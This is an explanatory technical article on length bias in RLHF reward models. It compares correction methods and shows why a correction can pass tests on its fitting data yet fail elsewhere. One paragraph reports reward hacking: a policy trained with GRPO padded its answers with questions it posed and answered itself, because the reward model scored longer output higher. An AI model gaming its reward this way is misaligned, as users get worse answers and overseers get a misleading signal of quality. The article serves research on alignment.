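# Testing Length-Bias Corrections for Reward Models Outside the Data They Were Fitted To

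## Reward models, length bias and the data a test can use

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that should reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model that already writes fluent text to give answers people like. Many reward models score longer answers higher regardless of quality, and language models trained on those scores tend to become wordy. Researchers have proposed dozens of corrections that change a reward model, its training or its scores so that length counts for less. They tested most of these corrections on data much like the data used to fit them, so it is unclear how the corrections behave on other data. A test should check separately whether the score still depends on length and whether it has become a better guide to quality,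 because a random score would not depend on length but would be useless as a guide.

Developers can score some tasks without a learned reward by using simple rules, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running tests on code. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, and developers still need a reward model for these.

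### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. Each item holds a prompt x, an answer that an annotator chose and another that the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a person, a language model acting as judge, or something as crude as a count of upvotes. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the reward r(x, y). To connect that number with the comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

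P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal rewards, 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3. The formula has no term for quality itself. Any feature that helps predict the choice lowers the loss, and length is an easy feature to pick up.

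Only differences in reward enter the formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state that comparisons determine a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. If r(x, y) becomes r(x, y) + b(x), the b(x) cancels, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. So a recipe with a reward of 4 is not necessarily a better answer than a proof with a reward of 1, since no training pair compared the two. A statistic that pools answers to different prompts picks up these arbitrary shifts.

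### Selecting answers and training on them

The policy is the language model whose answers the reward selects or shapes. The simpler use of a reward is best-of-N, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes as drawing N independent answers to a prompt from the policy and returning the one with the highest reward. This leaves the policy unchanged. Only the ranking of the N answers matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward or changing the reward's scale has no effect. But a slightly higher reward for longer answers can decide which answer is returned when several are nearly tied.

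Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO (two common methods of policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own answers of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. For a given reward the best policy has a known form:

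π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt again has no effect, but scale now matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. The formula also gives an idea of how a length premium grows. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for every extra 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and β is 0.05. If the starting model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, and one is 100 tokens longer, the trained policy writes the longer one e², or about 7.4, times as often.

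The penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a few high-scoring ones (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, *Loose lips sink ships*, 2023). A large β holds the policy close, while a small one permits more aggressive pursuit of reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). With no penalty, training can collapse onto answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, describes a case of such exploitation. When the engineers switched to GRPO with the reward model's score as the only signal, the policy began adding its own questions to its answers and then answering them, because the reward model scored longer output higher. The engineers brought length back down with a length penalty and a stronger drift penalty.

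### Length bias and its origins

A reward model has length bias when its reward depends on an answer's length in a way that the answer's quality does not justify. A correlation between reward and length is not enough to establish this bias, because an answer may be longer because it contains more useful content. The bias can also favor shorter answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines it as a preference for longer or shorter answers independent of quality.

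Researchers mostly measure the dependence with Pearson or Spearman correlation, both of which range from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises with the other, whatever the shape of the curve. Researchers can compute either one over all answers to all prompts together (pooled) or over the answers to a single prompt (within-prompt), in which case they usually average the results across prompts.

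Part of the bias comes from the comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to open questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, with dialogues for which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies. The preference labels favored the longer answer in 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 percent of pairs respectively, a fairly mild tilt. Yet in the reward models trained on these data, the within-prompt Pearson correlation between reward and length, over sets of eight answers, was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. WebGPT had the mildest tilt but the strongest correlation, so the tilt cannot be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward model kept scoring the two answers almost equally in most of them.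 The pairs it did separate widely were largely ones in which the longer answer was preferred, and in most of its confident mistakes it favored the longer answer. The model seems to learn about length from a minority of easy pairs before it learns much else.

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and also found, across 4,000 answers it scored, that longer answers tended to score higher. They treat length as a confounder because it is associated with both the content of an answer and the verdict of annotators, who tend to prefer longer text. They also warn that such a shortcut can hold in a held-out part of the same dataset, so a reward model that relies on it may look nearly perfect on that test and fail on other data.

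In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO training on these rewards lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2 percent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a reward for coming close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time, against 58 percent for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 percent. Singhal and colleagues concede that the simulated annotators may themselves favor length, but that alone does not explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48 and 52 percent of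 comparisons.

Language models now do much of the annotator's work, and they also tend to favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined how these judges rate medical answers. On one set of questions, a doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better when comparing answers to the same question from the same judge, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and its position in the list. Some of the longer answers may have been better.

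By 2026, reward models no longer all favored longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. On school mathematics problems, an older model built on the language model DeBERTa rewarded wordy correct answers, while four newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, penalized them. But on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, the pooled Spearman correlation between reward and length was positive for all five models, at 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. The same reward model can therefore look biased toward long answers on one dataset and against them on another.

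### The length-controlled win rate

A judge's preference for longer answers also distorts comparisons between finished policies. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a language model as a judge to compare a policy's answers with a baseline model's. The policy's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline, a version of GPT-4, against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9 percent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked to be detailed.

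Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the judge would prefer one model's answers to another's if the lengths were equal. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model m and a baseline b:

P(m preferred on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes each further increase in the difference count for less. The last term lets the gap between the models vary with the difficulty γ_x of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For the GPT-4 baseline, the range between concise and detailed shrank to 41.9–51.6 percent. Across models, the Spearman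 correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One limitation is that φ has a single value for each pair of models. If length sways the judge on essays but hardly at all on arithmetic, the adjustment is a compromise between the two.

### Four bodies of data

A claim that a correction works can rest on any of four bodies of data. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, serves to keep them apart.

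Liu and colleagues selected its 26 million training comparisons from a pool of 40 million, using human verification for a small part and language models for most of it. They trained the model on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry objective alone. Much of the model's length bias presumably comes from this training, though the underlying language model may contribute some.

Researchers estimate a correction's parameters from fitting data, which can be quite different from the reward model's training data. To correct this reward model, Fein and colleagues took 293 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, write 64 answers to each, for a total of 18,752. Their correction contrasts the longest answers with the shortest and needs no preference labels. The fitting data therefore differ from the training pairs in both their format and who or what wrote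 the answers.

A fixed benchmark consists of stored prompts and stored answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing those of older tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets and that, outside a subset for ties, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected answers, written by several language models. Random guessing would score 25 percent on those four-answer cases. A correction can change which answer ranks first but not the answers themselves.

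The policy's answers change with the reward. Fein and colleagues used the remaining 512 AlpacaEval prompts for best-of-64 selection, so the reward model selected 512 answers out of 32,768. A different reward would select a different set. Under reinforcement learning the effect compounds, because each update changes what the policy writes next. Lamparth and colleagues, who trained a policy against the same Skywork model, call the population of prompts and answers that a policy generates the policy-induced distribution. They contrast it with the audit distribution, on which researchers estimate and check how a reward depends on length. A correction can affect two policies differently even if its results on the audit distribution are the same.

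Tests depart from the fitting data to different degrees. The 512 prompts are new, but they come from the same collection as the 293, and the same small model answered both sets. A change in the type of prompt is a larger departure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling the length was associated with 0.59 more points on a rubric for one set of medical questions and 1.23 more for six-turn medical conversations, so a single length adjustment could not suit both. Answers from another model also count as a new distribution, because models differ in how they use extra words. One may add steps to an argument where another repeats itself. A new range of lengths counts too. A slope estimated on answers of 100 to 500 tokens is weak evidence about answers of 2,000, particularly if the effect of length levels off. A change of language alters the length measure itself, because the same content takes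 more tokens or characters in some languages than in others. Finally, the annotator can change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that estimates of how much a reward relies on a feature depend on who labels the data, and that a correction may succeed or fail depending on whether people or a language model supplied the labels behind it.

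## How the correction methods work and what each estimates from data

How much a correction is affected by new prompts, answers or annotators depends on what it estimated from its fitting data. Some corrections subtract an amount from the finished score. Others change the reward model's internal state, its training or the comparisons it learns from. Nearly all of them measure how the reward, or some signal behind it, varies with length in one dataset, and then treat that variation as error.

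### Adjusting the score afterwards

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens or characters, and α is a positive constant. The formula needs no fitting data, but someone has to choose α. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used a value from earlier work, 0.001 per character, which lowers the reward by one point for every extra 1,000 characters. Because reward models differ in scale, they found that this α reversed no preferences in some models with a strong length bias.

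For any given dataset, the value of α that removes the linear correlation between reward and length is Cov(r, |y|) / Var(|y|), the slope of a regression of reward on length. This slope is specific to the dataset, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the covariance can keep changing during reinforcement learning as the policy's answers change. For their length-penalty baseline, they tuned α by hand instead of calculating it from the slope.

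Huang and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve and estimate it from scored answers. They assume that a reward is the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + g(|y|)

The first part, r*, is the reward the answer should have had, and g is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate g they take the length and reward of every answer in a dataset and work out the typical reward at each length. The tool is LOWESS, a standard smoothing method. Around each length it fits a short straight line, giving nearby answers more weight than distant ones, and then refits several times with less weight on answers whose rewards lie far from the line. The result is a smooth curve f. The corrected lead of answer y₁ over answer y₂ is

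[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − γ[f(|y₁|) − f(|y₂|)]

The constant γ sets how much of the curve the method subtracts from the reward. At γ = 0 the reward is unchanged, and at γ = 1, the basic version of the method, it subtracts the whole curve.

Suppose an answer of 1,800 characters has a reward of 5.0 and one of 600 characters has a reward of 4.2, and the curve's values at those lengths are 4.5 and 3.0. The longer answer leads by 0.8, but answers of its length usually lead those of the shorter length by 1.5, so after full calibration the shorter answer wins by 0.7. With γ at 0.5, the longer answer still wins by 0.05.

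The curve recovers the bonus only under three assumptions. The data must contain enough answers near every length. The bonus must change slowly with length, so that answers of similar length have nearly the same bonus. And the average true quality, r*, must be the same at every length. The last assumption is the riskiest. At length ℓ, the curve estimates E[r* | ℓ] + g(ℓ), so any change in average quality with length is counted as part of the bonus g. If the extra 1,200 characters in the example are typically worth 1.0 in real content, the bonus is only 0.5, the longer answer is better by 0.3, and full calibration picks the wrong one. The curve also pools answers to all prompts, so if high-scoring prompts tend to get long answers, it includes that effect too.

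Huang and colleagues fitted a new curve for each dataset, using all the answers they were about to correct. For RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, that meant both answers to each of 2,985 prompts. Because they estimated the typical reward at each length from the same answers they subtracted it from, a low correlation between length and corrected reward was almost guaranteed. The procedure also needs a batch of scored answers before it can correct any of them. To train policies, they scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and corrected all 300,000 scores together. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. A developer who applied an old curve to new answers would be assuming that the typical reward at each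 length had not changed.

### Editing the reward model's internal state

The internal state that a reward model turns into a score is a long vector of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the space of these vectors that separates long answers from short ones. They average h over a set of long answers, subtract the average over a set of short ones, and scale the difference to length 1:

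p = (h̄_long − h̄_short) / ‖h̄_long − h̄_short‖

This vector p is the probe. The correction removes from every new h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

For length they set α to 1, which removes the whole component. If the last step of the reward model is a linear layer with weights w, the effect on the score follows directly:

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The adjustment is the answer's position along the length direction multiplied by w·p, the weight the final layer gives that direction. It lowers the scores of long answers relative to short ones if w·p is positive and raises them if w·p is negative. The same procedure can therefore correct a reward model that favors long answers or one that penalizes them, without anyone specifying the sign of the bias.

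The answers that go into the two averages determine what the probe captures. Fein and colleagues built one version from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept a correct one, and had the same model make it wordier, which raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. Both solutions answer the same problem correctly, so the difference between the averages should contain little besides wordiness. The version for AlpacaEval has no such control, because it contrasts the longest and shortest of many sampled answers. Long answers to an open question may also be more detailed or better organized, and if they are, p points partly toward those qualities and the projection removes them too.

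The other risk is that the direction itself changes between tasks. A reward model may represent padding in an arithmetic solution differently from length in an essay, and Fein and colleagues built a new probe for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from GSM8K. They also note that smaller or differently trained reward models can encode the same bias along several directions, and a single probe removes only one of them.

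Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust the activations of individual neurons throughout the network. Using 500 items from RewardBench, they record every neuron's activation after the last token of an answer and compute its Spearman correlation with the answer's length in characters. The neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations count as length neurons. The same procedure selects neurons for four other surface features: the number of paragraphs, overlap with the wording of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 items, so these neurons pass the same values to later layers whatever the answer's length.

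Shinoda and colleagues used the 500 items to choose the neurons, compute the medians, and set the number of neurons to edit for each feature, which they found by searching over 100 settings. The search gave about 21,000 neurons for one reward model, GRM, and 1,900 out of 2.2 million for the other, FsfairX. A neuron that tracks length on RewardBench may carry useful information on other prompts, where freezing it would do harm. Length may also affect the score through neurons that the method does not edit.

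The results suggest that the intervention left much of the length bias in place. On the rest of RewardBench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy on pairs whose better answer was shorter only from 77.93 to 78.02 percent, while calibration raised it to 85.95. Accuracy on pairs whose better answer was longer did not fall, whereas calibration lowered it by 1.7 points. Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids this trade-off, but a correction that changes so little would be unlikely to show one. The intervention had more effect when the corrected rewards were used to choose training pairs for DPO. It raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of reward model and policy, by between 0.4 and 4.4 points. The plain penalty of 0.001 per character raised that rate further in all four, though with a lower ordinary win rate.

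### Changing how the reward model learns

A developer who is willing to train a reward model can build the correction into the loss. Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 by training a small reward model to absorb the bias alongside a larger one that was to learn the rest. Chen and colleagues put both jobs in one network. Their method, ODIN, gives the reward model two linear output layers, or heads, that read the same internal state. One produces a quality reward r_Q and the other a length reward r_L. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two heads together have to explain the annotators' choices. A further loss pushes them apart:

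|ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The loss is smallest when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head correlates perfectly with it. Another term penalizes overlap between the two heads' weight vectors, and a normalization step prevents the quality head from meeting these conditions by shrinking to zero. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q as the reward.

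The method thus estimates the split between quality and length from 22,065 comparisons in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Each batch mixes answers to many prompts, so the loss controls a correlation pooled across prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect decorrelation is hard to reach with small batches when the reward model must also work on unfamiliar answers in reinforcement learning. Even on the OpenAssistant test set, the quality head was right on 82.4 percent of pairs whose better answer was longer and 45.4 percent of pairs whose better answer was shorter. An ordinary reward model scored 86.8 and 39.3 percent. The quality head's gap was smaller, but still much larger than one would expect from a score that ignored length, unless the pairs whose better answer was shorter were far harder.

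A correlation near zero also leaves room for dependence that does not follow a straight line. Very short and very long answers could both score low, for example, with the two effects cancelling. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim at a stricter condition, which they call counterfactual invariance: an answer's reward should stay the same if its length had been different and everything not caused by length had stayed as it was. Nobody observes such alternative answers. But a reward with this property must, in their causal model, be statistically independent of length, and data can show whether it is. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty for any difference between the bins' reward distributions:

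loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The sum runs over all pairs of bins, and P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is the largest squared gap between the two bins' averages of u(r), where u ranges over a rich family of functions. It responds to differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean.

Independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. If the long answers in the training data are worse, a reward model can add just enough reward for length to offset their lower quality exactly, and its scores will still be independent of length. If the long answers are better, the penalty makes the reward model less sensitive to real quality. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. This allows long answers to score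 higher overall if annotators chose them more often, which preserves the real quality differences reflected in the labels but also any length bias in them.

Wang and colleagues trained both versions on comparisons from the Alpaca dataset and then trained policies with PPO. At similar answer lengths, the policies generally did better against their starting model than policies trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty, though the paper shows this only in plots. They also had the reward models rank 50 sampled answers to each prompt, and a larger λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. This confirms that the penalty acts on length but does not show which value of λ is right.

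Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent and so also registers non-linear dependence. Their method, DIR, looks for a reward model that maximizes

I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; z)

The label z records only whether the chosen answer in a pair is longer than the rejected one. Li and colleagues cannot compute either term exactly, so they use a lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second. Maximizing the lower bound is ordinary Bradley–Terry training. They estimate the upper bound with a small classifier that predicts z from the difference between the reward model's internal vectors for the two answers. The estimate is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, minus the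 average it gives to labels taken from other pairs in the batch. If the internal vectors hold no information about which answer is longer, the two averages are equal. Training alternates between a few steps that improve the classifier and one step that changes the reward model so that the classifier does worse.

The bound is reliable only if the classifier is good at detecting length information. A two-layer network may miss information that the reward model can still use, or that would be easy to find in other kinds of answers. Because z is binary, a pair whose answers differ by five tokens counts the same as one whose answers differ by 500.

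Li and colleagues trained DIR on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers as well as their correctness, the pooled Pearson correlation between reward and length was 0.468 for DIR and 0.533 for an ordinary reward model. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods they compared, but most of the ordinary model's correlation remained. After PPO training with DIR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.20 on nine task benchmarks, compared with a baseline of 62.83. A 23-point rise on one of them, the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, accounts for 2.6 of those 3.4 points. Training with an existing Skywork reward model without DIR raised TriviaQA by 16 points, so only part of the 23-point rise can be due to the correction.

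Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a fitted curve during training. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. Then they freeze it and train a small network that takes only an answer's length as input and outputs a number f(|y|) that correlates as strongly as possible with the frozen model's rewards. The network can fit a nonlinear curve, so it can follow the bias Zhao and colleagues found, which rises and then levels off. In the last stage, they train the reward model again on the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, f(|y|))|, so that it keeps predicting preferences while losing its correlation with the curve. They alternate between training the two networks, eight steps each, because the shape of the remaining bias changes as the reward model changes.

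The curve is the same for every prompt and, as in calibration, includes any real quality that correlates with length in the fitting data. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether reward should be uncorrelated with length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. They fitted the curve to 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection. On test comparisons from the same collection, with a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 56.88 to 65.70 percent where the better answer was shorter and fell from 80.72 to 73.60 percent where it was longer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.14 to 69.75 percent. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.25 to 72.59 percent, so the reward became a somewhat better guide by that measure. Most of that gain did not require a curve, since their own implementation of ODIN, which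 doesn't use one, reached 71.38 percent.

### Changing the comparisons

If reward models learn the bias from their training data, one remedy is to change the data. Length balancing keeps equal numbers of pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter one won. Singhal and colleagues tried it along with other changes to the data. In Chen and colleagues' summary, these changes either made the reward model less accurate or did not reduce its correlation with length much. In the Skywork comparisons that Li and colleagues used, the chosen answers are already shorter than the rejected ones on average, yet an ordinary reward model trained on them still gave the correlation of 0.533. Balancing changes how often length predicts the label, but length and content still vary together within each pair.

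Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate length from content by rewriting answers. From 699,000 comparisons in a public collection called RLHFlow, they sampled 50,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly, but not extremely, longer. GPT-4o-mini then produced two kinds of variant. One keeps an answer's content but adds or cuts filler and repetition to match the length of the other answer in the pair. The other keeps the length but changes the content, for instance by removing a detail or substituting a fact. A classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

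Kim and colleagues next identified which pairs suffer from length bias. They discarded the original labels and scored every pair with a reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B. Suppose a long answer A scores higher than a short answer B. They replace A with A′, which has the same content at B's length, and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, length presumably determined the first result. They count a pair as biased when B outscores more than half of these rewrites, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47 percent). For each biased pair, the new training data include (A′, B) with B as the winner and (A, A″) with A as the winner, where A″ is a variant of A with the same length but worse content. The final set has 412,286 comparisons.

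The method rests on three assumptions: that content and length together determine an answer's effect on the reward, that a rewrite can change one without changing the other, and that a preference between answers of equal length reflects content. The third assumption relies heavily on the reference reward model, which supplies the new label for (A′, B). If it scores B higher for its tone, a reward model trained on that label learns to reward tone. The method may also introduce a new shortcut. In both example pairs, an original answer beats one that GPT-4o-mini rewrote, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the rewriting. Pairs in which a rewritten B beats the original A would counteract this, but only if there are enough of them.

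Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about chance, compared with 24.9 percent for the old model. The score no longer followed length on these pairs, but it was still a poor predictor of which answer people preferred. However, a policy trained on the new reward had a length-controlled win rate of 37.18 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.97 percent for the old reward.

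### Fitting data and test data compared

Huang et al. fitted their calibration on the same answers they tested it on. Chen et al., Shinoda et al. and Zhao et al. each ran some tests on held-out parts of the dataset their fitting data came from, and some on other prompts.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Fitting data | Data on which its authors tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None; the developer chooses α | None | Huang and colleagues used it as a baseline on the same data as calibration |
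| Calibration (Huang and colleagues) | Typical reward at each length | The test answers themselves | RewardBench; AlpacaEval; policies trained with DPO |
| Probe (Fein and colleagues) | Direction that separates long from short answers | GSM8K solutions, plain and padded; answers to 293 AlpacaEval prompts | GSM8K; RewardBench 2; 512 other AlpacaEval prompts |
| Inference-time intervention (Shinoda and colleagues) | Which neurons track length and four other features, how many to edit, and their medians | 500 RewardBench items | The rest of RewardBench; RM-Bench; policies trained with DPO |
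| ODIN (Chen and colleagues) | A quality head uncorrelated with length and a length head | 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons | OpenAssistant test set; policies on 300 prompts from the LIMA collection and on four task benchmarks |
| Causal regularization (Wang and colleagues) | A reward with the same distribution in every length bin | Alpaca comparisons | Policies trained with PPO, against their starting model |
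| DIR (Li and colleagues) | A classifier of which answer is longer, and internal vectors that defeat it | About 80,000 Skywork comparisons | RM-Bench; policies on nine task benchmarks and ArenaHard |
| FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues) | Curve of reward on length, and a reward uncorrelated with it | 30,000 Anthropic comparisons | 5,000 comparisons from the same collection; AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and IFEval |
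| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Which preferences switch when only length changes | 50,000 RLHFlow comparisons and their rewrites | RewardBench; RewardBench 2; Chatbot Arena; AlpacaEval |

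## Why a correction passes on the data it was fitted to

If a correction fits a straight line to rewards against length by least squares and subtracts it, the corrected rewards have no correlation with length on the answers used to fit the line. This is true for any reward model, even one that assigns rewards at random, so a developer learns almost nothing from seeing the correlation vanish on the fitting data.

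### Zero by construction

Take any set of scored answers with rewards r and lengths ℓ. The best-fitting line has the slope

α = Cov(r, ℓ) / Var(ℓ)

and the corrected reward is r′ = r − αℓ. Its covariance with length is

Cov(r′, ℓ) = Cov(r, ℓ) − α Var(ℓ) = Cov(r, ℓ) − Cov(r, ℓ) = 0

With zero covariance, the Pearson correlation is zero too. The quality of the answers appears nowhere in the calculation.

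Suppose three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have rewards of 1, 2 and 6. A line fitted to these rewards has a slope of 0.025 per word, and subtracting 0.025 for each word gives corrected rewards of −1.5, −3 and −1.5. Their correlation with length is exactly zero. The longest answer, which led the shortest by 5 points, now ties with it. The correlation would be zero whether the longest answer deserved its 6 or got it for its length, so it can't show whether the correction removed a sound judgment or a bias. The corrected rewards also still vary with length, since the middle answer now comes last.

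As an extreme example, if a reward model gives every answer 0.01 points per word plus a random number, the correction leaves only the random number.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of this result for several features at once. They regress the reward on length together with other features, such as how confident an answer sounds, and subtract only the length term. If they repeat the regression on the same data, the coefficient of length is zero and the other coefficients are unchanged, so an audit of the corrected feature passes by construction. However, a zero coefficient does not imply a zero correlation. If the reward model also favors confident-sounding answers, and longer answers in the data sound more confident, the corrected reward still rises with length.

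The probe that Fein and colleagues use can also make a correction succeed automatically on the answers used to build it. The probe p points from the average internal state of the short answers to that of the long ones, so removing the whole component along p makes the two averages identical. If the last step of the reward model is linear, these long and short answers then have the same average reward, whatever the probe has captured. Fein and colleagues avoided relying on this by testing the AlpacaEval probe on prompts that they had not used to build it.

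Corrections that act during training have no exact identity of this kind. ODIN, FiMi-RM and DIR each add a measure of length dependence to the loss, and training lowers that measure on the training comparisons as far as the Bradley–Terry term allows. Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset can show that the reward model has not merely memorized its training answers. But the prompts, range of lengths and annotators come from the same source, so the test doesn't show whether the correction still works when any of them change. On a different dataset, RM-Bench, DIR left most of the correlation between reward and length in place.

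### A slope belongs to a reward model and a dataset

When a developer applies the line to new answers, the outcome depends on the slope those answers would have given. Call it α_new. The same algebra shows that the corrected reward has a slope of

α_new − α

on the new data. If the fitting data gave 0.003 per word and the new data would have given 0.002, the corrected reward falls by 0.001 per word, and a reward model that favored long answers now favors short ones. Lamparth and colleagues accordingly describe the coefficient as a statistic of the reward, the chosen features and the data distribution together, and not as a property of the reward model.

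They also identify a case in which the problem disappears. If the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features in the regression, the regression recovers the same weights from any dataset in which those features vary separately. Length corrections seldom come close to this, because most of them use length as the only feature. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 for each word and 0.1 for each bullet point. A regression on length alone gives the slope

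0.002 + 0.1 · Cov(bullets, ℓ) / Var(ℓ)

With the same reward model, the slope of reward against length is 0.003 in a dataset where answers gain one bullet point per 100 words and 0.002 in one where bullet points are unrelated to length. Real quality affects the slope in the same way, so the slope is steeper in a dataset where longer answers tend to be better than in one where they are padded.

Lamparth and colleagues add that the slope can also change because real reward models are not linear in any manageable list of features. As a result, the same recipe, applied to the same reward model but fitted on two different datasets, can lead to policies with different kinds of outcome, such as an improvement in one case and an overcorrection in the other. They call this audit-distribution sensitivity and demonstrate it with a constructed mathematical example. *RBCorr* (2026) reports measurements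 for a different bias, the preference of language models for particular options in multiple-choice questions. Correction terms carried over from another dataset kept at least 80 percent of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain in only 22 percent of cases.

### A bias that levels off

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to an answer's score for each of its first 300 words and nothing for any further words. An answer of 100 words gets a bonus of 1, and answers of 300 and 600 words both get 3. A developer fits a line to answers of between 100 and 300 words and finds a slope of 0.01. Correcting for that slope removes the bias exactly in this range, so no test on answers of these lengths could find a fault.

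The developer then applies the line to two equally good answers, one of 300 words and one of 600. The reward model gave them the same bonus, so length had not biased the comparison. The line subtracts 3 points from the shorter answer and 6 from the longer, so the shorter one now scores 3 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference gives a 95 percent probability that the shorter answer is preferred.

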